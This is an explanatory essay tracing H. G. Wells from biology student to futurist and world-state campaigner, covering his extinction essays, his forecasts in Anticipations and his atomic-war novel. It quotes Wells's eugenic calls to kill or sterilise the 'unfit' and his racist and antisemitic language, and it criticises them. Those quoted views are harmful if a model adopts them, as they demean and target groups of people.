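# H. G. Wells: from science teacher and novelist to public futurist

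## How did a biology student come to write about the end of humanity?

Herbert George Wells (1866–1946) was an English writer who trained as a biologist and taught science before he made his name in the 1890s. His novels from that decade were each built on a single scientific or pseudo-scientific assumption. He called them scientific romances, and readers now call them science fiction. From 1901 he had a second career forecasting the human future and campaigning for a world state, a single political authority over all humanity. His training in biology gave him the idea that runs through most of his early work, that the human species is no more certain to survive than any other.

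### From the draper's shop to South Kensington

Wells came from a lower-middle-class family in Bromley, Kent. Between 1880 and 1883 he was apprenticed to drapers in Windsor and Southsea and to a chemist in Midhurst, Sussex, according to the timeline in Celebrate Woking's *H.G. Wells*. To escape these apprenticeships, he wrote to Horace Byatt, headmaster of Midhurst Grammar School, who offered him £20 for his first year as a pupil-teacher and £40 for his second, as Literary Hub's *On the Humble Childhood Beginnings of H.G. Wells* recounts. Schools could then earn government grants when their pupils passed science exams, and Lisa Lane's *Cram and Criticism* describes how Byatt, who knew little science himself, lent Wells the books and entered him for the exams. Wells did so well that in 1884 he won a scholarship to the Normal School of Science in South Kensington, and Byatt lost the pupil who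 earned him the most grant money.

Wells began his studies with the biology course of T. H. Huxley (1825–1895), a zoologist and Darwin's best-known public defender. He did badly in the later years, failed his third-year geology examination, and left in 1887 without a degree. He taught in schools in North Wales and London, studied alone in the evenings, and in 1890 took a London University degree with a first in zoology. He also coached correspondence students for the London examinations and wrote his *Text-book of Biology* (1893) for them. That year a burst blood vessel ended his teaching, and he turned to journalism for a living.

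Writers on Wells disagree about how long Huxley taught him. Lane gives both "one term" and "his year", and The Spectator (1934), reviewing his autobiography, gives a year. The letters in *Michael Foster and Thomas Henry Huxley Correspondence* allow for much less than either. Huxley went back to work on 4 October 1884, already ill. On 8 October his doctor ordered him to go south and do nothing for three or four months, and by 22 October Foster, a physiologist and close friend, had heard that he had reached Lugano. According to Leonard Huxley's *Life and Letters of Thomas Henry Huxley*, his father landed at Folkestone on 8 April 1885 and resigned the professorship early in May. He had meant to resume lecturing on his return, so he may have given a few lectures that spring. Wells therefore took a year's course in Huxley's department but could have heard Huxley himself for about a fortnight that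 autumn. The assistant, G. B. Howes, presumably taught much of the rest. Huxley had already trusted Howes to start the practical work without him, and Howes later wrote the introduction to Wells's textbook.

### What he took from Huxley

Lane thinks Wells's enthusiasm owed a good deal to Huxley's forceful lecturing and his skill at drawing on the blackboard. A fortnight is long enough to impress a student of eighteen, but hardly long enough to teach him a view of life. Wells complained in 1895 that in three years at South Kensington he had never exchanged more with his professors than "a rare 'good morning'". He must have got most of what he owed to Huxley from the syllabus and from print.

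The first idea Wells took from biology was that evolution has no goal. Natural selection preserves variations that help an animal leave offspring in its present surroundings, and nothing in the process aims at intelligence or at people. In *The Early Science Journalism of H.G. Wells*, a survey of ninety articles, most of them unsigned, Hughes and Philmus (1973) find that Wells treated evolution less as a theory than as the central fact of biology, geology and even solar physics. He concluded that *Homo sapiens* is an accident and an episode. In essay after essay until about 1896, he attacked the assumption that the universe is arranged around human beings.

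Degeneration was the Victorian term for evolution towards simpler forms. Wells's debt to Huxley is less direct here, because E. Ray Lankester was the biologist who had written most prominently on the subject. Mike Jay's essay *Man of the Year Million*, named after one of Wells's own, describes Wells as under Lankester's spell. Lankester's examples included the barnacle, a relative of the crab that no longer moves about, and the sea squirt, whose ancestors had well-developed eyes but which is now a shapeless bag that could be mistaken for a vegetable. If such changes are common, then "evolved" cannot mean "improved", and a comfortable species has some reason to worry that comfort could lead it to degenerate.

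In his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley rejected attempts by Herbert Spencer and others to derive social policy from the struggle for existence. He argued that this struggle had produced human beings, but that justice consists largely in restraining it, so ethical conduct works against the process that made humans capable of it. He did not think people could simply discard their inherited self-assertion, because a society without any would fall to outside enemies, though too much would tear it apart. Wells had left the college six years earlier and encountered the argument while working as a journalist.

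### The argument from the fossils

Wells began using this material while he was still teaching. "Zoological Retrogression", in the *Gentleman's Magazine* for September 1891, compares the course of evolution to a man's walk around a city. According to *The Beast Within*, by the archaeologist John McNabb (2015), the man takes side turnings, doubles back and sometimes goes underground. Wells added that degeneration need not be a dead end, since a degenerate mud-fish of the Silurian period was the ancestor of all land animals. Humanity might therefore have a long future of change ahead of it, or some humble creature, which he called the Coming Beast, might already be evolving to succeed it.

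"The Man of the Year Million", printed in the *Pall Mall Gazette* in November 1893, explores the other possibility, that humanity survives and changes. An invented German professor predicts that the organs of intellect (head, eyes and hands) will grow while the nose, external ears and gut wither. He expects our descendants to end up deep underground in baths of nutritive fluid, waiting for the sun to burn out. The joke has a biological weakness that soon mattered to Wells. Use and disuse of organs will change the species only if children inherit the effects, or if selection happens to favour the same changes.

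*The Extinction of Man* makes the fullest case against human permanence. Wells published it in the same newspaper on 25 September 1894 and reprinted it, slightly enlarged, in 1897. It begins by remarking that people find their own extinction incredible, as a young *Cephalaspis*, an armoured fish of the Silurian sea, might have done. The great reptiles of the Mesozoic era, the huge Titanotheria of North America and the sabre-toothed cats of Pleistocene South America all seemed as secure as humanity is now. All of them vanished, some at the height of their power, and Wells maintained that the rocks never show "a really dominant species succeeded by its own descendants". Usually, he argued, some rare and unimportant type spreads while the ruling species dies out, together with most of its near relations. For cases where there was no rival, he suggested disease, famine or the inefficiency that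 comes from an unchallenged life as the cause.

Wells next argued that human dominance is less complete than people suppose, because it ends at the low-water mark. Fishermen catch millions of herring, but life in the sea as a whole keeps changing regardless of them and might produce a competitor to humans. He suggested four possible successors to humanity, two from the sea and two from the land.

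Wells first considered crustaceans. Tropical land-crabs already breathe air, and he knew of no reason why such animals should not grow larger and range further inland. He cited the fossil *Paradoxides* as proof that creatures of the kind could reach six feet, and asked his readers to imagine a tiger that could take refuge in the sea. He then turned to cephalopods, the group that includes the octopus and the cuttlefish. Their relatives, the snails and slugs, have evolved to breathe air. Here the essay almost becomes a short story. Someone catches a large octopus off Kent, a Professor Gargoyle classifies it and forgets it, bathers begin to die, and within a few score years the animals are pursuing holidaymakers up the beaches.

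The third candidate was the migratory ants of Central Africa, which clear whole villages on the march. Something, perhaps ant-eating birds, was keeping them within limits, but Wells thought European settlers were quite capable of killing it off. The last was disease. Wells pointed out that bacilli are still evolving, just as people are, and that "some new and more terrible plague" might kill all of humanity where earlier ones had killed ten or thirty per cent. He concluded that every other dominant animal had been on "the eve of its entire overthrow" at the moment of its complete ascendancy.

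The fossils do refute the belief Wells set out to attack, that dominance protects a species from extinction. Dominant species of the past have died out, and a few such counter-examples are enough. The burden of proof is then on anyone who thinks humanity is exempt.

The argument is much weaker as a forecast. Wells chose his dominant animals from extinct ones, so all of them had already come to an end. He gave no way to identify a "really dominant species" before its fall. An "eve" can also be very long in geology, since the great reptiles held their position for well over a hundred million years. The rule therefore gives neither a date nor a probability. Wells was also wrong about his leading example. He believed that the great reptiles left no descendants, but birds descend from dinosaurs, a kinship that Huxley had argued for around 1870.

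Wells's four candidates are not equally plausible. *Paradoxides*, a trilobite, was nowhere near six feet long, though some ancient sea scorpions were, so his general point holds. Crabs and octopuses would need a long run of adaptations before they threatened anybody inland. Wells also claimed that people cannot seriously reduce the numbers of any sea animal that has a little intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his own reference to the butchery of whales, and twentieth-century whalers nearly wiped out several whale species.

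Disease is the easiest threat to imagine, because plagues are on record and germs breed fast. Wells left the biology out of the essay but explained it less than three months later, in a *Saturday Review* article on the rate of change in species. As Hughes and Philmus summarise its thesis, species change faster the more young they bear and the shorter their generations, so the true heirs of the future are small, fertile and quick to mature. That explains why a bacillus might evolve faster than its victims, but not why a plague would leave no survivors, which Wells only asserted in the earlier essay. He was careful there at first, calling the giant crab an "evolutionary possibility" and the man-eating octopus a remote one, but by the last paragraph he called the theme a "sober probability", and nothing in between justified the stronger claim.

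The essay also hardly considers one difference between people and the other animals on the list. People can respond to a new danger within a single generation, through quarantine, poison or a change of habits, whereas a mammoth had only the body and instincts it had inherited. Two years later, Wells made this difference central to his thinking.

### From essay to story

Wells ended the essay by complaining that if "some poor story-writing man" put such an idea into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. In "Popularising Science", published in *Nature* in July 1894, he had already advised scientific writers to structure their explanations like the detective stories of Edgar Allan Poe and Arthur Conan Doyle, giving the reader a problem to work on and the pleasure of seeing a generalisation emerge. Hughes and Philmus note that several of his own fantasies follow much the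 same plan.

In *The Time Machine* (1895), the traveller reaches a beach in the last age of the Earth, under a swollen red sun. He has already passed through a period of giant land-crabs, and now nothing seems to live except green slime. Then he sees something moving on a shoal, "a round thing, the size of a football perhaps", black against the red water, trailing tentacles and hopping about. He dreads lying helpless near it and climbs back on to his machine.

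In *The Time Machine and the End of Man* (1976), Alex Eisenstein argues that the tentacled creature is the last descendant of humanity. It is about the size of a human head, and it hops, as the men of the year million do on their great soft hands. In an episode that Wells cut after the serial version, the traveller also meets hopping, kangaroo-like creatures that Eisenstein takes for an intermediate stage. On this reading, the traveller recoils because some part of him recognises a relative. Eisenstein's ingenious reading would make the scene a study in degeneration, with the human line reduced to something like a polyp. But only months before, "The Extinction of Man" had named crustaceans and then cephalopods as possible heirs of the Earth, and the traveller meets giant crabs and then the tentacled creature. The simpler explanation is that Wells was using his own list. Either way, the scene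 removes the comfort that he attacked in the essays, because evolution has run to its end without producing anything that anyone could call higher.

The narrator of *The War of the Worlds* (1898) describes the invading Martians as little more than great heads supported on bunches of tentacles, with no digestive organs, living on the blood of others. He recalls that a speculative writer once predicted much the same body for mankind, a reference to "The Man of the Year Million". Jay concludes that the Martians are "in reality our own great-grandchildren". Eisenstein calls them an analogue, which seems safer. In a *Saturday Review* article of April 1896, Wells had ridiculed the idea of men on Mars and argued that anything alive there would differ from earthly creatures beyond the imaginings of nightmare. The novel's Martians are still nightmarish, but they also resemble what humans could become.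 They are an older species that has evolved further in a direction people may also be taking, and they have come to see people as food.

### Weismann and artificial evolution

While he was turning these ideas into fiction, Wells changed his mind about heredity. Many biologists and social thinkers of the 1890s still believed that characteristics acquired during a creature's life pass to its offspring, so that a blacksmith's children would be born a little stronger because of his years at the anvil. The German biologist August Weismann disagreed. He held that hereditary material, which he called germ-plasm, passes from generation to generation through the sex cells and is sealed off from the rest of the body, so the blacksmith's stronger arm could not affect it. New species could arise only through natural selection acting on variation within the germ-plasm. McNabb stresses how unpopular this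 view was at a time when the older doctrine was enjoying a revival, partly because the older doctrine gave people hope that social and moral improvement would accumulate through inheritance.

Wells also resisted Weismann's theory at first, objecting in the *Saturday Review* on 29 December 1894 that its immortal germ cells sounded like the old mystical notion that every individual had existed, ready formed, since the beginning of time. Hughes and Philmus find that he had accepted the theory by early March 1895, citing a light article on baldness as evidence. Jay dates the overthrow of his earlier hopes to 1896. The two dates are compatible, because Wells took some time to see what the theory implied.

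At first he drew a bleak conclusion, writing in a review of a group of biological optimists in *Nature* in August 1895 that "Natural Selection grips us more firmly than it ever did". If the effects of schooling do not pass to children, he reasoned, then education cannot redeem a declining family, and improvement can come only through the death or childlessness of the unfit. As another way out, he had already suggested in January 1895 that a living creature might be treated as raw material and remade by surgery. He tested the idea in fiction in *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), in which a vivisector carves animals into near-human beings who revert to beasts, and he came away thinking that the mind was a greater obstacle than the body.

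"Human Evolution, an Artificial Process", in the *Fortnightly Review* for October 1896, starts from the same biology but reaches the opposite conclusion about education. Wells argued that selection acts far less strongly on humans than on animals such as rabbits, and that civilisation obstructs it further, so people's inborn nature has hardly changed since the age of unpolished stone. He therefore attributed the differences between a Palaeolithic hunter and a modern Londoner to what each generation teaches the next, rather than to heredity. He described civilised man as a compound of the natural man, "the culminating ape", and the artificial man, a "highly plastic creature of tradition, suggestion, and reasoned thought". He saw even morality as a padding of emotional habits that society had suggested to the natural man.

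Weismann's theory had seemed to make education useless because Wells still assumed that education had to work through heredity. Once he saw tradition as a separate way of passing things on, the objection lost its force. The separation was even an advantage, since a lesson can spread in a few years while a change in the germ-plasm needs many generations. Wells called this second process artificial evolution. It also explained how people might work against natural selection, which Huxley's lecture had not done. Wells now hoped, in a passage Jay quotes, that education held "the possible salvation of mankind from misery and sin".

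The argument explains the past well. If inborn nature has barely changed in ten thousand years, heredity cannot account for the difference between living in caves and living in cities. The argument's implications for the future are less certain. Most traditions grew up without anyone planning them. Teaching made people civilised, but that does not show that anyone knows how to improve them further by teaching, or who should be trusted to try.

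Wells had an answer to the last question by 1897. In an article that year, which Hughes and Philmus quote, he allowed himself to dream of "an informal, unselfish, unauthorized body of workers" who would use education and moral suggestion to shape the minds and destinies of others. He did not say who would choose these people or what would keep them unselfish. In 1901 he named them the New Republic and predicted that they would come to run the world.

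## What did Wells forecast in 1901 and 1902, and how well did his method work?

Wells made that prediction in *Anticipations* (1901), nine papers that W. L. Courtney serialised in the *Fortnightly Review* as "An Experiment in Prophecy". Chapman and Hall published them as a book, which reached a second edition in 1902. The editor of a modern transcription of the serial calls the book an immediate bestseller.

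In the book edition of *Anticipations* (1902), Wells explains that he had tried putting his forecasts into a novel and found it unsatisfactory. A story has to be definite, so it "permits of no open alternatives", and a writer who wants readers to believe in an invented world cannot keep stopping to show that it is likely. He thought prophecy should follow the scientific method.

### One cause and its effects

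Wells started with land transport, which had already made the great cities and filled America with people. He thought its development depended on very little else, so its main course would stay the same even if Germany overthrew the British Empire. He could therefore forecast transport first, then work out how it would change where people lived, what classes they formed, and how they governed themselves and fought.

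He contrasted this with simply extending a trend, a mistake he admitted making himself. He had once assumed that London, having grown sevenfold in a hundred years, would continue to grow at that rate, and he had imagined the resulting crowds packed into giant tenements above roofed streets. His novel *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899) depicts roughly this London. He now saw that he had never asked what limits the size of a city.

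Wells argued that the daily journey limited a town's size. Most business required people to meet, and he assumed that nobody would regularly travel for more than an hour each way. A town's maximum radius was therefore the distance people could travel in an hour, and doubling their speed would quadruple the area it could cover.

| Means of travel | Speed (mph) | Greatest radius (miles) | Area (square miles) |
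|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| Horse | 8 | 8 | 200 |
| Cheap suburban transport | 30 | 30 | 2,800 |
| Fast transport for the better-off | 100 | 100 | 31,400 |

Railways had at first crowded people together, because they brought trade to the centres before anyone used them for short journeys. Wells expected cheap suburban travel to spread people out again. He thought that by 2000 a Londoner could live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. He compared four million people in the walkers' circle with forty million in the largest one, which works out at densities of 80,000 and about 1,300 people per square mile.

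The calculation shows only which land was within reach, and Wells knew that people might not settle there. He weighed the attractions of gardens, country air and a separate house against those of schools, shops, theatres and crowds, and correctly concluded that most families who could afford to move out would do so. He also thought the area between Washington and Albany would probably become urban, and in 1961 the geographer Jean Gottmann used the name Megalopolis for the nearly continuous belt of towns from Boston to Washington.

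His population forecasts were much too high. He thought it fairly safe to say that London, Berlin and St Petersburg would each pass twenty million, but in 2000 Greater London had about seven million and the other two had fewer. He also expected nearly all of Britain south of the Scottish Highlands to become one thinly built urban region. Trains and cars made that possible, but British governments prevented it with green belts and planning laws. Wells had treated settlement as a consequence of transport and had not considered that voters might want to stop such spread.

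### The record

Wells's forecast of motor roads came from asking why trains run on rails. The locomotive descended from mine-pumping engines that were too heavy for ordinary roads, so its builders put it on existing tramways, which were as wide as a horse-drawn cart. He concluded that railways were a historical accident and that travellers would prefer a vehicle that could go from door to door. He predicted lorries, private cars that could travel three hundred miles a day, and special roads for motor traffic. The roads would be surfaced with asphalt or, more probably, some new material, and would have separated directions and bridges at the junctions. This is a good description of a motorway, but he expected bus and haulage companies to build these roads and imagined thousands of miles of them in America and Germany by 1910. Italy opened its first motorway in 1924 and Britain in 1958.

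His chapter on war is the most impressive, but it also contains some of his worst errors. He saw that accurate rifles and long-range guns would end the cavalry charge. Armies would dig successive lines of trenches, observers in balloons would direct the guns, and a commander would sit at a telephone far behind a front where the firing never quite stopped. Whole nations would work for the war, and generals trained in the old methods would march boys to their deaths. Much of this happened in 1914. But Wells expected a thin line of a few thousand skilled marksmen, and the real armies had millions of conscripts. He also thought the deadlock he described would not occur in practice, because one side would be far more efficient and would win quickly, but on the Western Front it lasted more than three years.

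He was right about military aircraft and too cautious about the date. He wrote that an aeroplane would very probably have "soared and come home safe and sound" before 1950, and that armies would use it at once. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and Italian pilots were dropping bombs on Libya by 1911. Wells understood that whichever side commanded the air could see and bomb everything behind the enemy's lines, though he thought aircraft might fight by ramming each other with steel prows. He did not believe flying would ever seriously change ordinary transport, because he saw people as land animals who are easily made giddy.

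Wells was wrong about submarines. He could not imagine one "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea", and he said that raiders of merchant shipping would have a very short career. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in a morning, and by 1917 submarines were threatening Britain's food supply.

The tank shows how some of his forecasts went wrong. In a footnote Wells wrote that his "inductive reason" inclined him to expect a land ironclad, an armoured vehicle that could cross ground swept by rifle fire. But he could picture only smashed wheels and fleeing crews, and he admitted that he detested slow, defensive machines. He had changed his mind by 1903, when he wrote a story about them, "The Land Ironclads", and the British army first used tanks in 1916. With tanks, submarines and passenger aircraft, he let his own distaste or discomfort decide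 the question instead of following his method.

On languages, Wells argued that people would learn whichever one gave them the most science and serious thought. He judged English publishing so poor that French had better prospects, at least in Europe. He said English could become the universal language by 2000 only after an intellectual revival, and he saw no sign of one. English won easily, but his test may still have been reasonable, because the United States came to lead the world in science. In his next chapter he noted that the Americans were building a far more thorough system of scientific education than the British, but he did not revise his forecast about English.

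He did better with the great powers. He expected Germany to fight France, the Slavs and probably the English-speaking peoples on land and sea, in wars that would shatter the German Empire or force it to compromise. He also expected something like a federal Europe at the start of the twenty-first century. Euro notes and coins came into use in January 2002, although the European Union is not a federal state. But he expected Russia to become a land of famine and squalor, which does not fit the Soviet Union's rise as a superpower, and the federation of Britain and America that he thought probable never formed.

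Wells argued that democracy "must pass away inevitably by its own inherent conditions". He thought modern voters agreed on so little that a party could hold them together only by patriotism. Patriotism needed a foreign enemy, he reasoned, so competing parties would push each other towards war. He expected the first great defeat to discredit elected governments, which he thought were bad at preparing for war. The engineers, doctors and scientists who ran the railways, power stations and guns would then discover that they held the real power.

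Europe did drift into a disastrous war, but it destroyed the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires, while the parliamentary governments of Britain and France survived. Where old governments fell, revolutionaries, soldiers and party leaders took over. Wells had also thought it improbable that a ranting orator would ever again become the most powerful figure in a democratic state, because scattered suburban voters would no longer gather in halls to hear him. Radio soon let orators reach those voters at home, and Hitler used it extensively.

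### The New Republic

Wells gave the name "New Republic" to the technical class that he expected to take over. He thought it would begin as a loose movement of capable and sometimes wealthy people, "a sort of outspoken Secret Society" whose members might hold office in the governments they meant to replace. He saw early signs of it in American business trusts, in Andrew Carnegie's gifts to colleges and libraries, and in the Navy League, a private body that criticised British naval policy. He expected the movement to reform schools and publishing, then gain control of public services, and finally set the old governments aside and build a world state.

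Wells's argument is weakest where it assumes that people who know how to run things will agree on what to run them for. Engineers can settle whether a bridge will stand, but not who should pay for it or whose house should be demolished to make room. In 1914 British and German engineers had similar training, but they built guns for opposite sides. Wells described the coming power as that of "the thing that is provably right", which helps explain why he gave so little thought to how anyone might remove the New Republicans if they were wrong.

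### Those judged unfit

In the last chapter, Wells set out what these rulers would do with people who failed their standards. He mainly meant the People of the Abyss, his name for the unskilled poor whom machinery had left without useful work. The New Republic would discourage most of them from having children by spreading knowledge of contraception, clearing slums and making parents pay for their children's upkeep. He imagined these measures might prevent or dissuade about half of each generation worldwide from having children.

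In Wells's forecast, the New Republicans would tolerate a minority of people, those with transmissible diseases or mental disorders or an incurable craving for drink, only if they had no children. He saw no reason to suppose that the New Republicans would "hesitate to kill" those who broke this condition. They would also execute, with an opiate, criminals whose whole conduct showed them unfit for free life. Insanity would be a further reason to kill a serious offender, and suicide by the incurably ill or melancholy would be considered a courageous duty.

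His writing on race is inconsistent. He ridiculed the fashionable theory of a Teutonic and a Celtic race, and said the New Republic would not deal with people "as races at all" but would admit anyone of any colour who was efficient enough. He said it would treat Jews like everyone else. He repeated insults about their looks, manners and honesty, answered each by saying that many Gentiles were no better, and expected intermarriage to end their separate existence within a century or so. Yet he also claimed that whole masses of humanity were inferior "in their claim upon the future". He wrote that the world was not a charity and that the "swarms of black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who did not meet the new standard would have to go.

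Readers have objected to the chapter since it was published. The editor of the serial text calls it Wells's strongest statement in favour of eugenics, the programme of altering the population by controlling who has children, and accepts the charges of racism and antisemitism. Wells's defenders can reply that he was forecasting other people's opinions. Most of the worst sentences take the form "they will hold" or "I anticipate", and a forecaster has to be free to predict things he dislikes.

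That defence fits Wells's grammar better than his argument. He said that the whole meaning of the world "as I see it" is that the inefficient must disappear, so he was giving his own opinion. Speaking for himself, he also called the families of the sick poor horrible and criminal, and he promised that the new policy would begin to raise the average human being again. In the chapter on war he had already said that victory would go to a nation that firmly "educates, sterilizes, exports, or poisons" its poorest people. He plainly wanted most of what he predicted, if not all of it.

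The policy also conflicts with his own account of poverty. In his third chapter he described the Abyss as "a recruited class, not a breeding multitude". He thought new machines kept putting people out of work, and that those people tended to die early and leave few surviving descendants. If he was right, preventing births among the poor would not abolish the class, because the next invention would put more people into it. Yet in his last chapter he described the Abyss as a breeding-ground. He had also argued in 1896 that civilised people differed from savages because of education, not heredity, which is a good reason to try improving education before resorting to sterilisation.

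He soon retreated from part of this. In *Mankind in the Making* (1903) he argued that nobody knew enough about heredity to breed people for ability or beauty, though the following year he told the Sociological Society that improvement might come from sterilising "failures". In *A Modern Utopia* (1905) he ruled out lethal chambers for adults but still allowed the state to kill severely deformed infants. He also argued at length against the belief in superior races. He took much longer to reject compulsion, but the declaration of rights he published in 1940 forbade sterilisation without consent.

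### The case for an inductive future

On 24 January 1902 Wells defended forecasting in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London. His text, *The Discovery of the Future* (1913 edition), begins by distinguishing a legal type of mind, which judges an act by something already fixed, such as a law or a promise, from a creative type, which judges it by its results. If keeping a solemn promise would now cause great suffering, a purely legal mind would still keep it and a purely creative one would break it without hesitation. Most people waver between the two.

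Wells argued that people rely on the past because they believe it can be known and the future cannot. But memory covers only a person's own life, and written history only a few thousand years. Geologists had learned about much earlier times by asking what must have caused the rocks and fossils they found. Wells called the result the inductive past. He argued that investigators could build up an inductive future by studying the causes now at work as thoroughly. This would be general knowledge and could not foretell any one person's fate. Science already aimed at prediction, since astronomers foretell the movements of the planets and chemists had described elements before anyone found them.

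The comparison is useful but imperfect. Geologists can check the many traces of a past event against one another, but the future has left no traces, and a cause at work today may interact with another that nobody knows about. New knowledge is the hardest thing to predict. The philosopher Karl Popper later argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

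Wells next took up the objection that human beings are unpredictable. He asked his audience to imagine tipping out a cartload of sand. Anyone can predict roughly what shape the heap will take, even without knowing where a particular grain will land, because the differences between the grains average out. Insurers rely on the same principle when they estimate how many of their customers will die in a year without knowing which ones.

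Averaging works when each case is largely independent of the others, as grains of sand are. Wells saw that people influence one another, and that one man, Napoleon, had seemed able to redirect a continent. He admitted that if such people really change history, a forecaster can say only what will follow if people act in a certain way. But he did not believe they do. He thought the course of events would have been much the same if Napoleon, Julius Caesar and several others had been exchanged at birth, because larger forces were acting through them.

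He offered this as a belief, with little evidence. He then fell back on a weaker claim, that a great man's lasting effects will fit the general forecast even though his "accidents and accelerations and delays" cannot be estimated. That may be true over several centuries, but it is not much help to people who have to live through the delay. People with the creative mind also need better forecasts than this, because they propose to break promises, and in *Anticipations* to take lives, for the sake of results they expect.

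Wells said it was almost certain that crowded populations would soon spread out, and that the mass of white people would become better educated and more efficient within two or three decades. The Spectator (1902), reporting the lecture a week later, found it curious that he had left out what Japan might do to modernise China. The criticism is fair to the lecture, but in *Anticipations* he had considered a union of eastern Asia under Japanese leadership and judged it the less likely outcome.

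Near the end he returned to the subject of "The Extinction of Man". Something might strike the Earth from space, or a new disease might kill everybody. Poisonous vapour might fill the air, new animals might hunt people down, or some drug or madness might ruin their minds. He thought none of these could be ruled out scientifically. Last, he listed what he called a "reasonable certainty", that the sun would cool and the Earth would freeze with everything on it.

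By Wells's own standards, this was the safest forecast in the lecture, since he had said that until human beings enter the calculation, "the inductive future is as real and convincing as the inductive past". But he got the direction of the change wrong, even though he followed the best science available. Physicists did not yet know about nuclear fusion and thought that the sun shone by slowly contracting, which could keep it hot for only some tens of millions of years. The sun is actually growing brighter, and it will probably make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, long before the Earth could freeze.

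He then told his audience that he did not believe in any of these endings. He admitted that he had no scientific grounds for rejecting them and did so "entirely by an act of faith", because he had come to believe in a purpose in the world and in the greatness of human destiny. His one encouragement was life's long ascent from a clammy creature in the Carboniferous swamps to the people in the lecture hall. Seven years earlier he had known better than to argue this way, since every species that has died out also had an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the beginning of life.

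## Why did Wells campaign for a world state, and what came of it?

In *Anticipations*, Wells had treated the world state as inevitable, but from about 1903 into the Second World War he argued that people had to build it, and soon. His reasons hardly changed in those forty years, but every few years he had a new idea of who would build it.

### The argument

Wells spread his argument over dozens of books. Put in order, it runs like this:

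1. Transport and weapons now act across the whole world.
2. Political authority does not. Each sovereign state rules its own territory and recognises nobody above it.
3. Sovereign states within reach of one another will sooner or later go to war.
4. Science keeps adding to the power to destroy, and adds much less to the power to defend or escape.
5. Nothing short of a single authority over all the states can stop these wars.
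6. Therefore wars will grow more destructive until a world state replaces the separate states or civilisation breaks down.

Wells put the fourth premise most plainly in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel about atomic war. He wrote that the power to strike a blow was always growing, but that there was "no increase whatever in the ability to escape". In a 1921 preface he added that separate sovereign states were no longer possible, and that trying to keep them would "heap disaster upon disaster".

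The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Someone could accept the first four and still think that treaties, a balance of power or fear would keep the peace. Wells did consider fear, but in the novel it makes matters worse, because each government attacks first to use its bombs before it loses them. Since 1945 the nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with one another, which counts against him, although eighty years is a short trial and a single failure would be enough to support his case. A single authority does not guarantee peace either. The United States had one in 1861, and more than 600,000 Americans died in the civil war that followed.

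### The English-speaking peoples and the samurai

At first Wells expected the world state to grow out of a union of the British Empire and the United States. Duncan Bell, in *Founding the World State*, thinks scholars have paid too little attention to how conflicted his early views were. From 1902 Wells belonged to the Co-Efficients, a dining club founded by the socialist reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb. Some members wanted to make the Empire a closed trading bloc. Wells recalled in his autobiography that he had told them the Empire must lead to a world state or it was nothing. In 1906 he toured the United States, and in *The Future in America* he accused its citizens of "state-blindness", meaning that they were too busy with private affairs to recognize their part in running the country. A federation of English-speakers would in any case have left most of humanity either outside it or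 under its rule.

In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), Wells described a fully established world state. Two English travellers in the Alps find themselves on a planet beyond Sirius that has the same geography as Earth and a counterpart of every person, but a better history. A single state governs the whole planet, because Wells thought that an ideal country could no longer keep its neighbours out, even on an island. The state owns the land and the sources of power, finds work for anyone who needs it, and keeps a card with each person's thumbprint.

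A voluntary order called the samurai governs this planet. Any healthy adult with the right schooling may join by keeping the Rule, which forbids alcohol, tobacco and betting, and requires each member to spend a week every year alone in some wild place, without books or money. The order resembles the guardians in Plato's *Republic* and raises the same problem of who is to control them. Wells had thought harder about this than when he described the New Republic. Membership is not hereditary, and at least a tenth of the supreme assembly must come from outside the order, because there is "a sort of wisdom that comes of sin and laxness". But only samurai can vote, so Utopians who dislike the way the order governs can change it only by joining and keeping the Rule.

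In his 1938 essay *H.G. Wells, A Study in Utopianism*, the Marxist critic Christopher Caudwell objected that people's standards of reason and justice depend on their place in society. Wells's perfectly reasonable state therefore did not appeal to the devout or to businessmen, and others suspected that it would be dull. Caudwell made too much of these differences, since the devout and businessmen both want to avoid war. But the argument for a world state justifies only an authority strong enough to prevent war. The world state in Wells's *A Modern Utopia* also owns the land and decides who may vote and have children, and the more a world state does, the fewer people will agree to it.

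Wells looked for real samurai in the Fabian Society, a small socialist body he had joined in 1903. The Webbs and the playwright George Bernard Shaw led it, and it worked through research and quiet influence on politicians. In February 1906, in a paper called "Faults of the Fabian", he told the members that their society was too small and too poor, and that it should recruit by the thousand. By December he had turned the dispute into a vote of confidence in the old leaders. Shaw defeated his argument in a single speech, and Wells withdrew his challenge without a vote. He won a seat on the executive the next year and resigned from the society in 1908. He had failed to win over a few hundred people who already agreed with him about most things, though part of his diagnosis was right, since membership did grow quickly in these years.

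### Atomic war

In *The World Set Free*, disaster persuades people to accept a world state. Wells took the novel's science from *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged in the dedication that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford had worked out in Montreal that a radioactive atom gives off energy as it turns into an atom of another element. The energy is large, but it comes out at a fixed rate that nobody knew how to change. In the novel, a professor shows an Edinburgh audience a bottle of uranium weighing fourteen ounces. He tells them that it holds at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal, and asks what would happen if someone could release that energy faster. The figure was cautious, since splitting every atom in the bottle would release as much energy as burning more than a thousand tons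 of coal.

In Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, a chemist called Holsten discovers how to release atomic energy in 1933, using a speck of bismuth. Twenty years later, atomic engines ruin the older industries and put millions out of work. In 1956 the Central European powers attack a Slav confederacy, France and Britain come to its aid, and both sides have atomic bombs.

Each of Wells's bombs is a black sphere, two feet across, of an invented element called Carolinum. The airman bites through a celluloid stud to let in air, which activates a coating called the inducive. The inducive starts the outer layer of Carolinum decaying, and the decay releases more inducive, which sets off the next layer. The bomb bores into the ground and goes on exploding there like a small volcano. It gives out half its energy in seventeen days and half of the remainder in the next seventeen. After *t* days a fraction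 (1/2)^(*t*/17) is left, which is less than one per cent after four months. Wells also wrote that some bombs erupt for years, which is possible on his figures only if the decay takes a very long time to reach the core.

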